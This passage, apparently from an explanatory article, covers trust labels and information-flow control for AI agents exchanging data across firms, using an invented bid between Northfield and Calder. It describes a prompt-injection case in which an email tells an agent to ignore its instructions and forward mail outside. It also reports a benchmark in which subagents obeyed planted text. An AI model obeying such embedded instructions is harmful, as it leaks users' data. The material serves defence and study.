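# Trust labels on data exchanged between AI agents of different organisations

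## What trust labels are, and what changes between firms

A trust label is a machine-readable mark on a piece of data that specifies who may learn the data (a confidentiality label), how far anyone may rely on it (an integrity label), or both. An integrity label records which sources may have influenced the data, and so how far the data is allowed to affect an action. Computer scientists developed the theory of these labels in the 1970s, largely for military systems that held secret files alongside ordinary ones. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which read material from many sources and then act on it.

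Labelling within a single firm is mostly an engineering matter, because the firm controls the software that attaches the labels, carries them along as programs copy and combine data, and blocks forbidden actions. When labelled data moves between firms, it crosses a trust boundary, the point where it passes from software that one principal controls to software that another controls. (A principal is a person, firm or program on whose behalf data is owned, read or changed.) The receiving firm gets labels it did not write, and the sending firm depends on the receiving firm to enforce them but cannot inspect that enforcement.

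### Agents, tools and planted instructions

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can call tools, which are functions outside the model that do things like search a mailbox or send a message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. The program passes the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either text or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

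In this loop, the model only requests a tool call, and the application around it decides whether to run it, so the application can check the call first. But the tool's result is added to the same conversation as the user's instructions, and the model may treat text in that result as another instruction, which is called prompt injection. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a line telling the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

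Developers have tried training models to resist such text and filtering it out. Costa and colleagues class these defences as probabilistic, because they may catch a given attack but can't guarantee it. The alternative is information-flow control, which tracks labels through every step of a computation to enforce rules about where data may go. An email from a stranger is labelled untrusted, and so is whatever the model writes after reading it. A monitor, which is software outside the language model, tracks these labels and allows or blocks actions. It blocks an email to an outside address if the decision to send it was based on untrusted text, whether or not it detects an attack.

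Agents from different makers also need common formats for reaching tools and one another. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the protocols that supply these formats. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. A server exposes tools and data through a standard interface, a client on the agent's side mediates access, and the model decides when to make a call. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. An agent publishes an Agent Card describing what it can do, and other agents can then send it tasks, follow their progress and collect the results.

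The main design choice in A2A is what Xiong and colleagues call opaque execution, which means an agent does not have to expose its plans, tools or prompts to the agent that gives it work. Firms that deal with competitors will want this. But Xiong and colleagues point out that opacity also makes it harder to debug a failure, verify what happened and decide who is liable. They expect serious use to require more telemetry and better audit trails than the protocol guarantees. They also find that in MCP it is much harder to standardise trust in a server than to standardise how the server exposes a capability, which is easy.

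### A joint bid

Suppose two rival makers of machine parts, Northfield and Calder, prepare a joint bid for a contract that neither could fill alone. They will probably bid against each other next year. Each firm has an agent, and the two agents exchange messages over A2A. The firms and all the figures are invented.

Northfield's agent sends the unit cost of a housing, 40 euros, with a confidentiality label that reserves it for Calder's bid agent only. Northfield wants the figure used only to calculate this bid, because anyone at Calder who knew it would know how low to go to undercut Northfield in a later tender. Calder's agent sends a laboratory result, the fatigue strength of a bracket, with an integrity label that marks it as trusted. Northfield will size its housing to fit that bracket, so if the figure is wrong, Northfield will have to guarantee a part designed using the wrong figure.

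### How labels combine

A trust label is of little use to either firm if it disappears when someone does arithmetic on the data. Ordinary access control has roughly this defect, because it decides whether a program may open a file but doesn't control what the program does with the contents afterwards. Encryption protects a message in transit, but that protection ends when the reader decrypts the message to use it. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) points out that neither mechanism directly enforces rules about where information flows.

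The standard theory comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). It assigns every piece of stored data to a security class and defines a flow relation between classes, where A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. A further rule fixes the class of anything computed from two inputs. Denning argues that if A may flow to B, and B may flow to C, then A must be allowed to flow to C, since a program could get the same effect in two steps. She also argues that the class of a result must be at least as restrictive as the class of each input. If the sum of *a* and *b* could flow somewhere that *a* alone could not, a program could set *b* to zero and leak *a* as the sum.

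The result's class should also be no more restrictive than the inputs require. If two inputs may each flow into class C, a program could copy both there and combine them, so a ban on moving the combined value into C would achieve nothing. The right class is therefore the least restrictive one that respects both inputs. It is called the join of their classes, written A ⊔ B. A finite set of classes with such an ordering, a join for every pair and a lowest class forms a lattice, which gives the theory its name.

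For confidentiality, the most useful lattice for two firms is one in which a label is the set of permitted readers. A smaller set is more restrictive, and the join is the intersection. Costa and colleagues give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read: only B and C may read anything derived from both. In the joint bid, the readers of Northfield's housing cost are Northfield's agent and Calder's bid agent. Say that Calder's bracket costs 25 euros, and that Calder allows its bid agent and its own sales team to read that figure. The combined cost of 65 euros then has a single permitted reader:

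{Northfield's agent, Calder's bid agent} ∩ {Calder's bid agent, Calder's sales team} = {Calder's bid agent}

Integrity labels are ordered the opposite way. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and untrusted is the more restrictive because untrusted data may be used for less. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats data derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted. If Northfield's agent works out a wall thickness from Calder's laboratory result and a table on a public website, the thickness is untrusted however good the laboratory was. A richer scheme records the set of possible writers. The join of two labels is then the union of their sets, since everyone who could have influenced either input could have influenced the result.

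Information can also move without being copied. Denning's example is a program that sets *b* to zero only if *a* is zero. If *b* was not zero at the start, anyone who looks at *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was zero, even when the assignment never ran. Calder's agent could leak information in the same way. If it lowers its quotation in another tender only when Northfield's housing costs less than 45 euros, the quotation carries information about that cost even though it doesn't include the figure.

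Two early models turned such orderings into rules for running programs. The Bell-LaPadula model formalised the US Defense Department's rules for secrets. A program may read only data at or below its own level of secrecy and write only at or above it, so secrets cannot move to a lower level. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the source of what is now called the Biba model, reversed these rules to protect integrity. Under its strict policy, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to places no more trustworthy than itself.

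The report also considers a less strict rule, the low-water mark. A program may read anything, but its own integrity level falls to the lowest level it has read and does not recover. The report calls this "rather disagreeable", because a single careless read can make a program's own work inaccessible to it. An agent faces much the same problem once its conversation includes an untrusted web page.

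Secrecy and integrity labels have to stay separate. If both used one scale, the secrecy rule would allow information to move only up and the integrity rule would allow it to move only down, so nothing could pass between levels. Ray (2018), in course notes at Colorado State University, concludes that a system needs two independent labels. Agent systems follow this practice. Their monitors typically check that the decision to take a consequential action arose only from trusted data, and compare the recipients with the permitted readers before data leaves.

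### Loosening a label on purpose

Joins can only tighten a label. On their own they would block the joint bid, because the customer has to see a price and only Calder's bid agent may read the 65-euro figure. Somebody must therefore loosen the label deliberately. Loosening a confidentiality label is called declassification, and it lets more principals read the data. Loosening an integrity label is called endorsement, and it raises the label so that the data may influence more actions.

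Sabelfeld and Sands argue in *Declassification* that some systems would be useless without a way to release secrets. A statistician needs the average from a secret list of salaries, and even a failed password check reveals that the guess was wrong. The difficulty is releasing only what is intended. They classify approaches to this by what is released, who releases it, where in the system and when. A policy that covers only one of these can fail on another. In their example, a shop may log up to four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase. If the policy doesn't specify who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number.

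The bid price can reveal a secret in a similar way. Suppose that both firms agree to release the total of 65 euros to the customer and to Calder's sales team. The sales team already knows that the bracket costs 25, so it can work out Northfield's 40 by subtraction. Adding a margin that the team does not know would make the 40 harder to infer, though two or three bids at the same margin might make it easier again. Neither firm should be able to release the total alone, because it derives from both firms' secrets, but a label that lists only the permitted readers does not record whose secrets they were. The decentralised label model, whose labels name their owners, was a response to this problem.

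Endorsement usually follows some check on the data. *Information Integrity Policies*, by Li, Mao and Zdancewic, mentions a program that verifies a digital signature on data from the network and then treats the data as sound. A person can also endorse data. In the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built, a user can endorse a whole email listing ten tasks, and the agent then carries them out without asking the user to approve each one. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users declassify data in bulk this way, because they judged that whether a private item may be shared depends too much on the situation.

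An endorsement is only as reliable as the check behind it, and the label does not record what that check was. Li and colleagues show a short program that accepts a number from anyone, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and then endorses the result as fully trusted by a principal named Alice, although the program has established only that the number is not negative. Calder's laboratory result may have been endorsed because an engineer signed off the test, or because a script confirmed that the figure fell within a plausible range. Northfield receives the same label, "trusted", in both cases.

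### Who bears the loss

Suppose Calder never ran the fatigue test, and its agent sent a figure from a supplier's brochure with a trusted label. Northfield's monitor works correctly. It finds the label and allows the figure to set the wall thickness, and the housings crack in service under Northfield's guarantee. A better monitor would not have prevented this, because Northfield's monitor enforced the label it received. Northfield needed Calder to label the figure accurately, and a careless label would do it the same harm as a dishonest one.

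Sharing the unit cost can also go wrong in a different way. Northfield labels the cost accurately, but Calder's software drops the label. The 40 euros reaches the sales team, and Calder wins next year's tender by a euro. Northfield loses again, this time as the sender. It knew the label was honest because it wrote the label itself, but it also needed Calder to obey it.

A false integrity label harms the receiver, who relies on the sender to label data honestly, while an ignored confidentiality label harms the sender, who relies on the receiver to obey it. In the other cases, the harm falls mostly on whoever is at fault. A firm that labels its own secrets too loosely exposes itself, and a firm that acts on data marked untrusted takes the risk knowingly. But an over-strict confidentiality label can stop a partner from doing its share of the work, and a customer who buys a cracked housing is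 harmed by decisions they had no part in.

Li and colleagues define integrity and confidentiality labels as exact mirror images, with one lattice as the other turned upside down, but observe that they are "not completely symmetric in applications" once the principals distrust one another. Their account suggests one reason. An integrity label concerns where data came from, and a confidentiality label concerns where it will go. Past events can leave evidence, so Calder could attach the laboratory's signed report or the raw measurements, and Northfield could, at some expense, repeat the test. No such evidence can exist for the unit cost at the moment of sending, because the misuse that Northfield fears has not happened yet. Northfield can at most hope for evidence about the software that will hold the figure, or a penalty if the figure gets out.

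A program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything, as *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on the Biba model, observes. Northfield can therefore protect its cost by not sending it, but it cannot stop Calder from sending a false test result. Its defence is to relabel the result as untrusted on arrival. Each firm can always protect itself by withholding its own data or discounting what it receives, but if Northfield withholds its cost and discounts Calder's result, there is no joint bid. Labels between firms are useful only to the extent that they let the firms withhold and discount less.

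### Four questions for any label that crosses a boundary

What a label is worth on the far side of a trust boundary depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Who issued the label, and is it bound to this data? Northfield has to know that the word "trusted" came from Calder and that nobody has moved it from one test result to another. A digital signature over the data and the label together can settle this, provided that Northfield knows which key is Calder's. It settles nothing else: a signature on a brochure figure verifies just as well as a signature on a measurement.

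2. Is the label true? The MITRE report concedes that its strict policy prevents sabotage "only to the extent that integrity levels are properly assigned", and someone outside the system does the assigning. For a confidentiality label the question is a little different, since the label is closer to an instruction than to a report. It can still be wrong. If part of the 40 euros is a price that Northfield's own supplier gave it in confidence, Northfield may have had no right to name Calder's agent as a reader.

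3. Do both sides read it alike? Li and colleagues describe several kinds of integrity label that look the same on the page. In one, the set {Northfield, Calder} lists everyone who may have altered the data, so each extra name makes the data less reliable. In another it lists everyone who trusts the data, and each extra name makes it more so. A receiver that took one kind for the other would rank its data backwards. Ordinary words are no safer. To Calder "trusted" might mean that the figure came from its own database, while Northfield takes it to mean that an accredited laboratory measured it.

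4. Will the receiver obey it? Calder's agent may have a monitor or it may not, and opaque execution keeps Northfield from finding out. Even a monitor that works today may be gone after the next software update, and the unit cost will still be worth something then.

The answers are surprisingly independent of one another. A label can be authentic but false, and even a true label that both firms understand the same way may have no effect on what Calder's software does.

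### What the usual threat model leaves out

Research on labelled agents mostly does not address these questions, and does not need to in the setting it has chosen. A threat model lists which parts of a system an attacker may control and which parts are trusted. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages, the language model, the system messages and the tool descriptions. Their attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources, and can observe the effects of some tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues likewise trust the user, the planning model and the tool implementations. They claim that information-flow control provably eliminates prompt injection where data is "appropriately labeled" and the policies are correct. That condition is reasonable inside one firm, because the firm can check whether it holds.

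In this design, a tool reads from a data store and returns what it found with a label attached, so trusting the tools means assuming that the labels are true. There is little doubt about who issued a label, because only the firm's own software could have attached it, or about what the label means, because the whole system uses a single set of labels. When the result comes from Calder's agent instead, Calder's programmers wrote the code that attached the label, and Northfield has no more reason to trust that code than to trust Calder.

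Obedience is even harder to guarantee between firms. Northfield's monitor checks that each recipient of the unit cost is a permitted reader. Calder's bid agent is one, so the monitor lets the message through. The guarantee covers only what Northfield's software does, not what happens to the 40-euro figure at Calder.

Running a monitor of the same design at Calder is not enough, because the design treats the user as trusted, and Calder's user works for Calder. Kolluri and colleagues' rule for tools that send data out allows a call if all recipients are permitted readers, or if the decision to make the call arose in a trusted context. The second condition lets users release data on purpose, which is sensible when the data belongs to them or their employer. But it also applies when a Calder employee tells the agent to forward Northfield's unit cost to the sales team. As long as nothing untrusted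 has entered the conversation, the monitor will correctly follow its policy and let the figure through.

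## The decentralised label model: labels that name their owners

Older systems for controlling information flow relied on a single universally trusted principal to do all the declassifying. Northfield and Calder share no such principal. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) presents a label designed for this situation, in which every restriction has an owner who can loosen that restriction but nobody else's. *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) sets out a complete rule for changing labels and a counterpart for integrity.

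A label in this model is a set of policies. Each policy consists of an owner, whose data went into the value, and the readers to whom that owner is willing to release it. A label with two policies looks like this:

{o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3}

Both policies apply at once, so the effective reader set is the intersection of their reader lists, which here contains only r2. A principal that owns no policy in the label does not restrict who can read the data, and anyone may read data with the empty label {}. In this notation an owner is not automatically a reader, so o1 has to list itself if it wants to see the data.

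### Acting for another principal

Principals can be people, programs, groups or roles, and some can act for others. If p acts for q, written p ≽ q, p has all of q's powers, including the power to read whatever q can read and loosen any policy that q owns. The relation is transitive, and every principal acts for itself. For example, an engineer who acts for the group "bid team" can read data whose label names only the group.

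Adding p ≽ q requires only q's authority, since q is the one giving power away. Each firm can thus manage its own staff without a central administrator, but it can also extend access to another firm's data. Suppose the 40-euro housing cost has the label {Northfield: Calder}. Calder can make its sales team act for Calder, and the team may then read the figure without any declassification or consent from Northfield. Naming Calder's bid agent instead of the whole firm would help only if Calder could not delegate the bid agent's powers, and presumably it can.

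### Changing and combining labels

When a program copies a value from one variable to another, the copy takes the label of its new location. The copy is safe if the new label is at least as restrictive as the old one. Myers and Liskov list four changes that are always safe:

- removing a reader
- adding a policy
- adding a reader who can already act for an existing reader
- replacing an owner with a principal that acts for that owner

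The general rule allows any sequence of these steps. A policy J covers a policy I if the owner of J acts for the owner of I, and everyone who may read under J may also read under I. A label L1 may change to L2, written L1 ⊑ L2, if every policy in L1 has a policy in L2 that covers it. So {Bob: Amy, Bob} may become {Bob: Bob; Amy: Carl}, because Bob's new policy has the same owner and fewer readers, and Amy's extra policy only adds a restriction. Myers and Liskov proved that the rule permits all safe changes and no unsafe ones, relative to a simple formal meaning for labels.

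The join of two labels is simply the union of their sets of policies:

L1 ⊔ L2 = L1 ∪ L2

A running program has the authority of some set of principals, possibly none, and it may declassify data by weakening or deleting the policies that those principals own. To write this as a rule, let LA contain a policy with no readers, {p: }, for each principal p whose authority the program has. The program may then declassify L1 to L2 if

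L1 ⊑ L2 ⊔ LA

The policy {p: } is the strictest that p could own, so it covers all of p's policies in L1, and L2 can loosen them. L2 itself must cover every other policy in L1. This is also why each owner needs a separate list of readers. A label with one set of owners and one merged set of readers would allow the same people to read the data, but it wouldn't show which owner imposed each restriction.

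### Guarantees about who wrote the data

An integrity policy has the same form, with writers in place of readers. The policy {o: w1, w2} means that o guarantees that only w1 and w2 have affected the value. Since integrity reverses the ordering, adding a writer or removing a guarantee is always safe, and the empty label {} is the most restrictive because it contains no guarantees.

Calder's fatigue result might arrive with the integrity label {Calder: Laboratory}, while Northfield's variable for the wall thickness of its housing requires {Northfield: Laboratory}. The writers match, but Calder cannot act for Northfield, so the rule blocks the assignment. Northfield must first endorse the result, which in this model means adding its own guarantee. The label improves on the bare word "trusted" because it shows who vouches for the figure, but it doesn't show why. Myers and Liskov leave a principal's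 reasons for adding a guarantee outside the model's scope.

They also noticed that code can damage integrity without reading any extra data, since a routine that is supposed to add two numbers might do something else. Each function therefore needs an integrity label too, and the author of the code should usually appear in it as a writer. If Calder's software converts the laboratory's measurements into a fatigue strength, the accurate label is {Calder: Laboratory, Calder}.

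### The tax form

In Myers and Liskov's main example, Bob prepares his tax return with a spreadsheet he trusts and WebTax, a program he doesn't trust. WebTax comes from a firm, Preparer, and uses the firm's private database, which might contain secret methods for minimising tax. Bob wants a finished form without revealing his income to Preparer, and Preparer wants to sell forms without revealing its database to him.

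Bob's data has the label {Bob: Bob} and the database has {Preparer: Preparer}. Whatever WebTax computes from both has the label {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}. No reader is on both owners' lists, so nobody may read the intermediate results. WebTax can still compute with them, because in this model information leaks only when it leaves the system through an output channel. An ordinary network connection has the label {}, and {Bob: Bob} ⊑ {} is false, so WebTax cannot send Bob's data over one.

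When the form is ready, WebTax uses Preparer's authority to delete Preparer's policy. The form now has the label {Bob: Bob}, so Bob can read it. WebTax never had Bob's authority, so it could not have deleted his policy, and Bob can know this without inspecting the code. Preparer can reduce its risk by giving its authority only to the small routine that releases the finished form.

The form still reveals something about the database, so Bob could submit many returns and work out Preparer's methods from the results. Myers and Liskov argue that this is not a practical problem if Preparer can charge more per form than the information in it is worth to Bob. The model determines who may release data, but the owner has to judge how much a release reveals.

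### The label of the joint bid

Northfield's housing cost has the label {Northfield: Calder}. The delivery date in the bid depends on how many brackets Calder can make in a month. Calder labels that capacity {Calder: Northfield, Laboratory}, because the laboratory has to schedule its tests. The bid derives from both figures, so its label is

{Northfield: Calder} ⊔ {Calder: Northfield, Laboratory} = {Northfield: Calder; Calder: Northfield, Laboratory}

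The effective reader set is {Calder} ∩ {Northfield, Laboratory}, which is empty. Calder cannot read the bid because it did not list itself as a reader of its own capacity. *Decentralized Robustness* (Chong and Myers) later changed the notation so that an owner always counts as a reader, which is closer to what most people would expect. The customer has to wait for both firms under either version.

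| Step | Label on the bid | Readers, original notation | Readers if owners always count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid computed | {Northfield: Calder; Calder: Northfield, Laboratory} | nobody | Northfield, Calder |
| Northfield adds the customer | {Northfield: Calder, Customer; Calder: Northfield, Laboratory} | nobody | Northfield, Calder |
| Calder adds the customer | {Northfield: Calder, Customer; Calder: Northfield, Laboratory, Customer} | Customer | Northfield, Calder, Customer |

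Northfield cannot take the last step on Calder's behalf. With only Northfield's authority, LA is {Northfield: }. Neither this label nor a version of Calder's policy with an extra reader covers Calder's original policy. Likewise, if Calder goes first, it cannot take the last step on Northfield's behalf.

In practice, both firms might give their authority to one small release program. In the 1997 paper's bank example, a program called the totaller similarly acts for both the bank and a customer, so that it can add the customer's private transaction to the bank's private record of its assets. Myers and Liskov suggest that the totaller could be a certified industry component, which the customer might trust more than the rest of the bank's software.

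### Influence over what is released

The declassification rule checks whose authority a program has, but not who influenced the program. Suppose Northfield's release program accepts the name of an item from Calder's agent and releases that item to the customer and Calder's sales team. Northfield expects the name to be "bid total", but Calder's agent sends "housing cost". The program has Northfield's authority over both figures, so the rule allows it to release either. In effect, Calder has declassified Northfield's secret without the authority to do so.

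Robust declassification rules this out. It requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who merely watches it. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a violation in one line:

p := u × s

Here, s is secret, everyone can see p, and u is an untrusted variable that starts at zero. A passive observer sees only zero, but an attacker who sets u to 1 sees the secret.

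Earlier definitions assumed a single attacker. Chong and Myers extended them to the decentralised model, in which each principal may regard every other principal as a possible attacker. In their example, Alice and Bob submit secret bids in a series of auctions. Alice needs to know that Bob cannot have her bid declassified before he submits his own. She also needs to know that he cannot make the program release her credit card number, or her bid in the next auction, by swapping the contents of the variable that holds her bid. Bob needs the same assurances about Alice, and both may worry about the auctioneer.

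A programming language can enforce the property by restricting declassification to points in the program that the data's owner trusts. A policy for GitHub's labels in the Model Context Protocol applies the same idea to a messaging tool.

### A bid built from a bid that nobody can read

Northfield's release program could accept Calder's input if it first checked and endorsed it. But endorsement can also be exploited. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) point out that languages designed for robust declassification did not limit how secret the data a program endorsed could be. They illustrate the danger with a sealed-bid auction run by an auctioneer whom both bidders trust.

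1. Alice sends her bid with a confidentiality label that allows release only if she and Bob both agree. The auctioneer endorses the bid and broadcasts it under that label.
2. Bob cannot read the bid, but he can write an instruction that sets his own bid to Alice's plus one. His bid has the same confidentiality label as hers, so the flow from one to the other is legal.
3. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid as though Bob had chosen the number himself.
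4. The auctioneer declassifies both bids, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

The mistake was to endorse a value that its supplier could not have read. No secret leaked before it should have. In next year's tender, where the lowest price wins, Calder would subtract one instead. This kind of attack is possible wherever someone can alter data without reading it. Kanniwadi and Myers mention a Unix process that can write to a file it cannot read, and encryption schemes that let an outsider change a hidden message in a predictable way. Cryptographers call such schemes malleable, which gives the property its name.

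The missing condition, which Cecchetti and colleagues call transparent endorsement, is that a program may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could read it. Nonmalleable information flow combines this condition with robust declassification. In the auction, the remedy is to give Alice's bid a confidentiality label that names only Alice, instead of the stricter but less secure label that required both bidders' agreement. Copying Alice's bid into Bob's then breaks the ordinary flow rule.

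The definition is still changing. The 2017 version is based on the endorsements and declassifications that occur as a program runs. Kanniwadi and Myers consider only outward behaviour, and require that every attacker who can alter data they cannot read has an equivalent who cannot alter such data. If the auction program always returned zero, no bidder could gain anything from its endorsements, but the older definition would still reject the program because of them, while the newer one would accept it. Kanniwadi and Myers also describe a type system that enforces the property among principals who distrust one another, and they checked the proofs by machine.

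### Labels in agent software

A descendant of the model, disjunction category labels, now appears in software for AI agents. Stefan (2012) presents these labels as a simpler alternative that does not rely on a central hierarchy of principals. Each label is a pair of Boolean formulas over principals, ⟨S, I⟩, with S for secrecy and I for integrity. According to the documentation of *lio-0.9.2.2*, a Hackage library that implements the labels, data may flow from ⟨S1, I1⟩ to ⟨S2, I2⟩ if S2 implies S1 and I1 implies I2.

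In this notation, the secrecy formula for Northfield's cost is Northfield ∨ Calder, and the formula for Calder's capacity is Calder ∨ Northfield ∨ Laboratory. The bid has to satisfy both formulas, whose conjunction simplifies to Northfield ∨ Calder. "Customer" does not imply that formula, so the bid cannot flow to the customer.

The simplification has a drawback for rival firms. In Myers and Liskov's model, Calder can be a reader of the 40 euros while Northfield alone has the power to release it. The library, according to its documentation, treats every principal in a clause such as Northfield ∨ Calder as an owner, and code with any one owner's privilege can override the clause. By naming Calder as a reader, Northfield would also let Calder's privileged code release the figure. Waye, Buiras and colleagues (2015) warn in *It's My Privilege* that misusing these privileges can compromise security.

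*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses the labels to restrict what an agent can do. The agent acts by writing short Haskell programs, whose types show what effects they may have on the outside world. The developer specifies the required type, and before any program runs, a type checker rejects it if it does not match. To control information flow, the developer requires a type from LIO, the library that implements disjunction category labels. LIO gives each computation a current label, which reflects everything the computation has read so far.

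In the example, a program fetches a page from an outside website, phony.com, and then tries to write the contents to a destination with the integrity label "user". After the fetch, the integrity part of the current label is "phony.com". Since "phony.com" does not imply "user", LIO stops the program with an error when it tries to write. LIO attaches the "phony.com" label inside the agent's own program, so the example involves no label from another party.

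A current label that falls with every careless read is the low-water mark that the MITRE report describes as disagreeable. LIO avoids this with a function called toLabeled, which runs a subagent in isolation so that only the subagent's label changes when it reads the web page. The subagent returns its result in a sealed wrapper with a label attached. The main agent can pass the wrapper on without opening it to a messaging tool, which checks the label and the recipient.

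Zhou and colleagues tested the system on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, using 105 combinations of 21 office-messaging tasks and five attacks. The models they used resisted all 105 even without label policies. To simulate a stronger attacker, they made any subagent that received the planted text obey it, by replacing the subagent's whole prompt with that text. They ran the 105 combinations seven times for each of four models, or 735 attacks per model. The system stopped all 735 for every model with policies on, and between 425 (Claude Opus 4.7) and 621 (GPT 5.4) with policies off.

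The policies also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Opus 4.7 completed 351 of the 735 tasks with policies on and 523 with them off. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 294 with them on and 494 with them off. A competing design called CaMeL, in which the model writes its whole program before it sees any data, did worse on the ordinary benchmark. With Opus 4.7 and the simplest form of attack, CaMeL completed 24 of 105 tasks under its policies, compared with 52 for Zhou and colleagues' system.

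The perfect score against attacks follows from the design. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain agents, as long as everything an agent writes passes the type checker first. The proof requires the whole application, including the code around the agents, to be written in Haskell. If Calder's agent is a separate program on Calder's computer, the proof does not cover it.

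### The platform that everyone has to trust

Myers and Liskov explicitly depend on a similar condition, that their programs run on a trusted execution platform that enforces the label rules. The trusted computing base, the components that must behave correctly for the security claim to hold, includes the hardware, the operating system, the means of authenticating principals and the checker that inspects programs before they run. They applied the model in Jif, an extension of Java that checks most flows at compile time, partly because a failed run-time check can itself reveal a secret. But a compile-time check protects Northfield's cost only if Calder runs the program that passed it.

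The tax example fails without this platform. If WebTax runs on a computer that Bob completely controls, Bob can steal the database, whatever its label. Northfield is in Preparer's position as soon as the 40-euro figure reaches Calder. Northfield is still the only principal entitled to loosen the policy {Northfield: Calder}, but Calder can ignore the policy on a computer that it controls.

In Chong and Myers's formal semantics, a principal gives weight to a policy only if the policy's owner can act for that principal. Northfield cannot act for Calder, so from Calder's point of view Northfield's policy restricts nobody. This does no harm on a shared platform, because the platform permits a change of label only if it is safe from every principal's point of view. But on a computer that only Calder controls, nothing ensures that a change is safe from Northfield's point of view.

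Data can lose its label when it moves between two computers, even if both enforce labels correctly. Data entering a system takes the label of the input channel it arrives through. Northfield's computer might send the cost through a channel labelled {Northfield: Calder}, while Calder's administrator has labelled the receiving channel {Calder: Calder}. Northfield's policy is then lost, and Calder can declassify the figure with its own authority. Calder could also send it back to Northfield through a channel that leaves it with no restrictions. Myers and Liskov warn that administrators have to choose channel labels carefully so that data cannot lose its restrictions by leaving a system and coming back. Between firms, each administrator chooses the labels at only one end. Two later systems, DStar and Fabric, address the problem of enforcing labels between computers that do not trust each other.

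## DStar and Fabric: labels between computers that do not trust each other

For Northfield's label to keep protecting data sent to Calder, Calder's computer has to enforce the same restriction that Northfield's computer did, and Northfield needs a reason to believe that it will. Two research groups built systems to address this problem. *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, Stanford, 2008) presents DStar, a network protocol that connects operating systems that already enforce labels. *Fabric* (Liu, George and colleagues, Cornell, 2009) combines a programming language with a storage system and uses the owner-and-reader labels of the decentralised model. Neither system has a machine that everybody must trust. The owner of each piece of data decides which machines may handle it, and software checks that decision before the data moves.

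### Labels made of categories

Zeldovich and colleagues had in mind sites like PayMaxx, a payroll service whose faulty code let an unsophisticated attacker download 100,000 users' tax forms. They treated such code as hostile and, rather than improve it, tried to control where it could send its output.

A DStar label is a set of categories. A secrecy category restricts who may receive a message, and an integrity category restricts who may have sent it. Data may flow from L1 to L2, written L1 ⊑ L2 as before, if L2 contains every secrecy category in L1 and L1 contains every integrity category in L2. Data can therefore gain secrecy categories and lose integrity categories as it moves, but not the reverse. Only a process that owns a category can ignore that category's restriction. Any process can create a category, which it then owns, and can grant ownership to others.

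In the payroll example, the database has one secrecy category for each employee. The code that fills in an employee's tax form runs with that employee's category in its label but doesn't own the category. It can read the employee's record but cannot send anything to a process that lacks the category. The front-end process, which communicates with the employee's browser, owns the category and can release the finished form.

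### A message from Northfield to Calder

An operating system's own categories mean nothing on another machine. Each machine in DStar therefore runs an exporter, a program that translates between local categories and DStar categories, which mean the same everywhere. No other process sends or receives DStar messages directly over the network. If both firms ran DStar, the 40-euro housing cost would travel like this:

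1. Northfield's agent has a local secrecy category for the cost in its label. It passes the message to Northfield's exporter, and the operating system checks that the message has the category too.
2. The exporter translates the local category into the matching DStar category.
3. The agent also supplies certificates. The exporter checks that they show Calder's exporter to be trusted with this category, and refuses to send the message if they don't.
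4. The exporter encrypts the message, with its whole label, and sends it.
5. Calder's exporter translates the DStar category into a local category on Calder's machine. If the message had an integrity category, Calder's exporter would also check that Northfield's exporter was trusted with that.
6. Calder's operating system delivers the message only to a process that has the local category in its label or owns it.

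The rule for the whole trip is

L(sender) ⊑ L(message) ⊑ L(receiver)

where the first comparison ignores categories that the sender owns and the second ignores categories that the receiver owns. Northfield's machine checks the first half and Calder's machine checks the second. The message needs a label of its own because neither machine can see how the other has labelled its processes.

### Delegation certificates

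The name of a DStar category contains its type, an identifying number and the public key of the exporter that created the category. Other machines automatically trust that exporter with the category. The creator can extend this trust to another exporter by signing a delegation certificate, which names the other exporter by its public key and has an expiry date. The second exporter can delegate to a third, and so on, but each must be able to show the whole chain of certificates back to the creator. Since the creator's key is part of the category's name, anyone can check the chain without a central authority. These certificates cover only whether a machine may handle a particular category, unlike the certificates that identify AI agents.

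The certificates make it hard to forge a label. If an accredited laboratory creates an integrity category for its results, Calder's exporter can attach that category to a fatigue strength only if it has a chain of certificates starting with the laboratory's key. But once the laboratory delegates to Calder, Calder can attach the category to any figure, including a false one.

A certificate also records only that somebody decided to trust a machine, not what software the machine is running. DStar runs on two research operating systems that enforce labels, HiStar and Flume, and also on Linux, where every program on the machine has to be trusted to respect the labels. Northfield cannot tell from the public key which of these Calder runs. Zeldovich and colleagues suggest that remote attestation, a hardware-backed statement of which software a machine is running, could solve this, but they did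 not build it.

### The tax-form server

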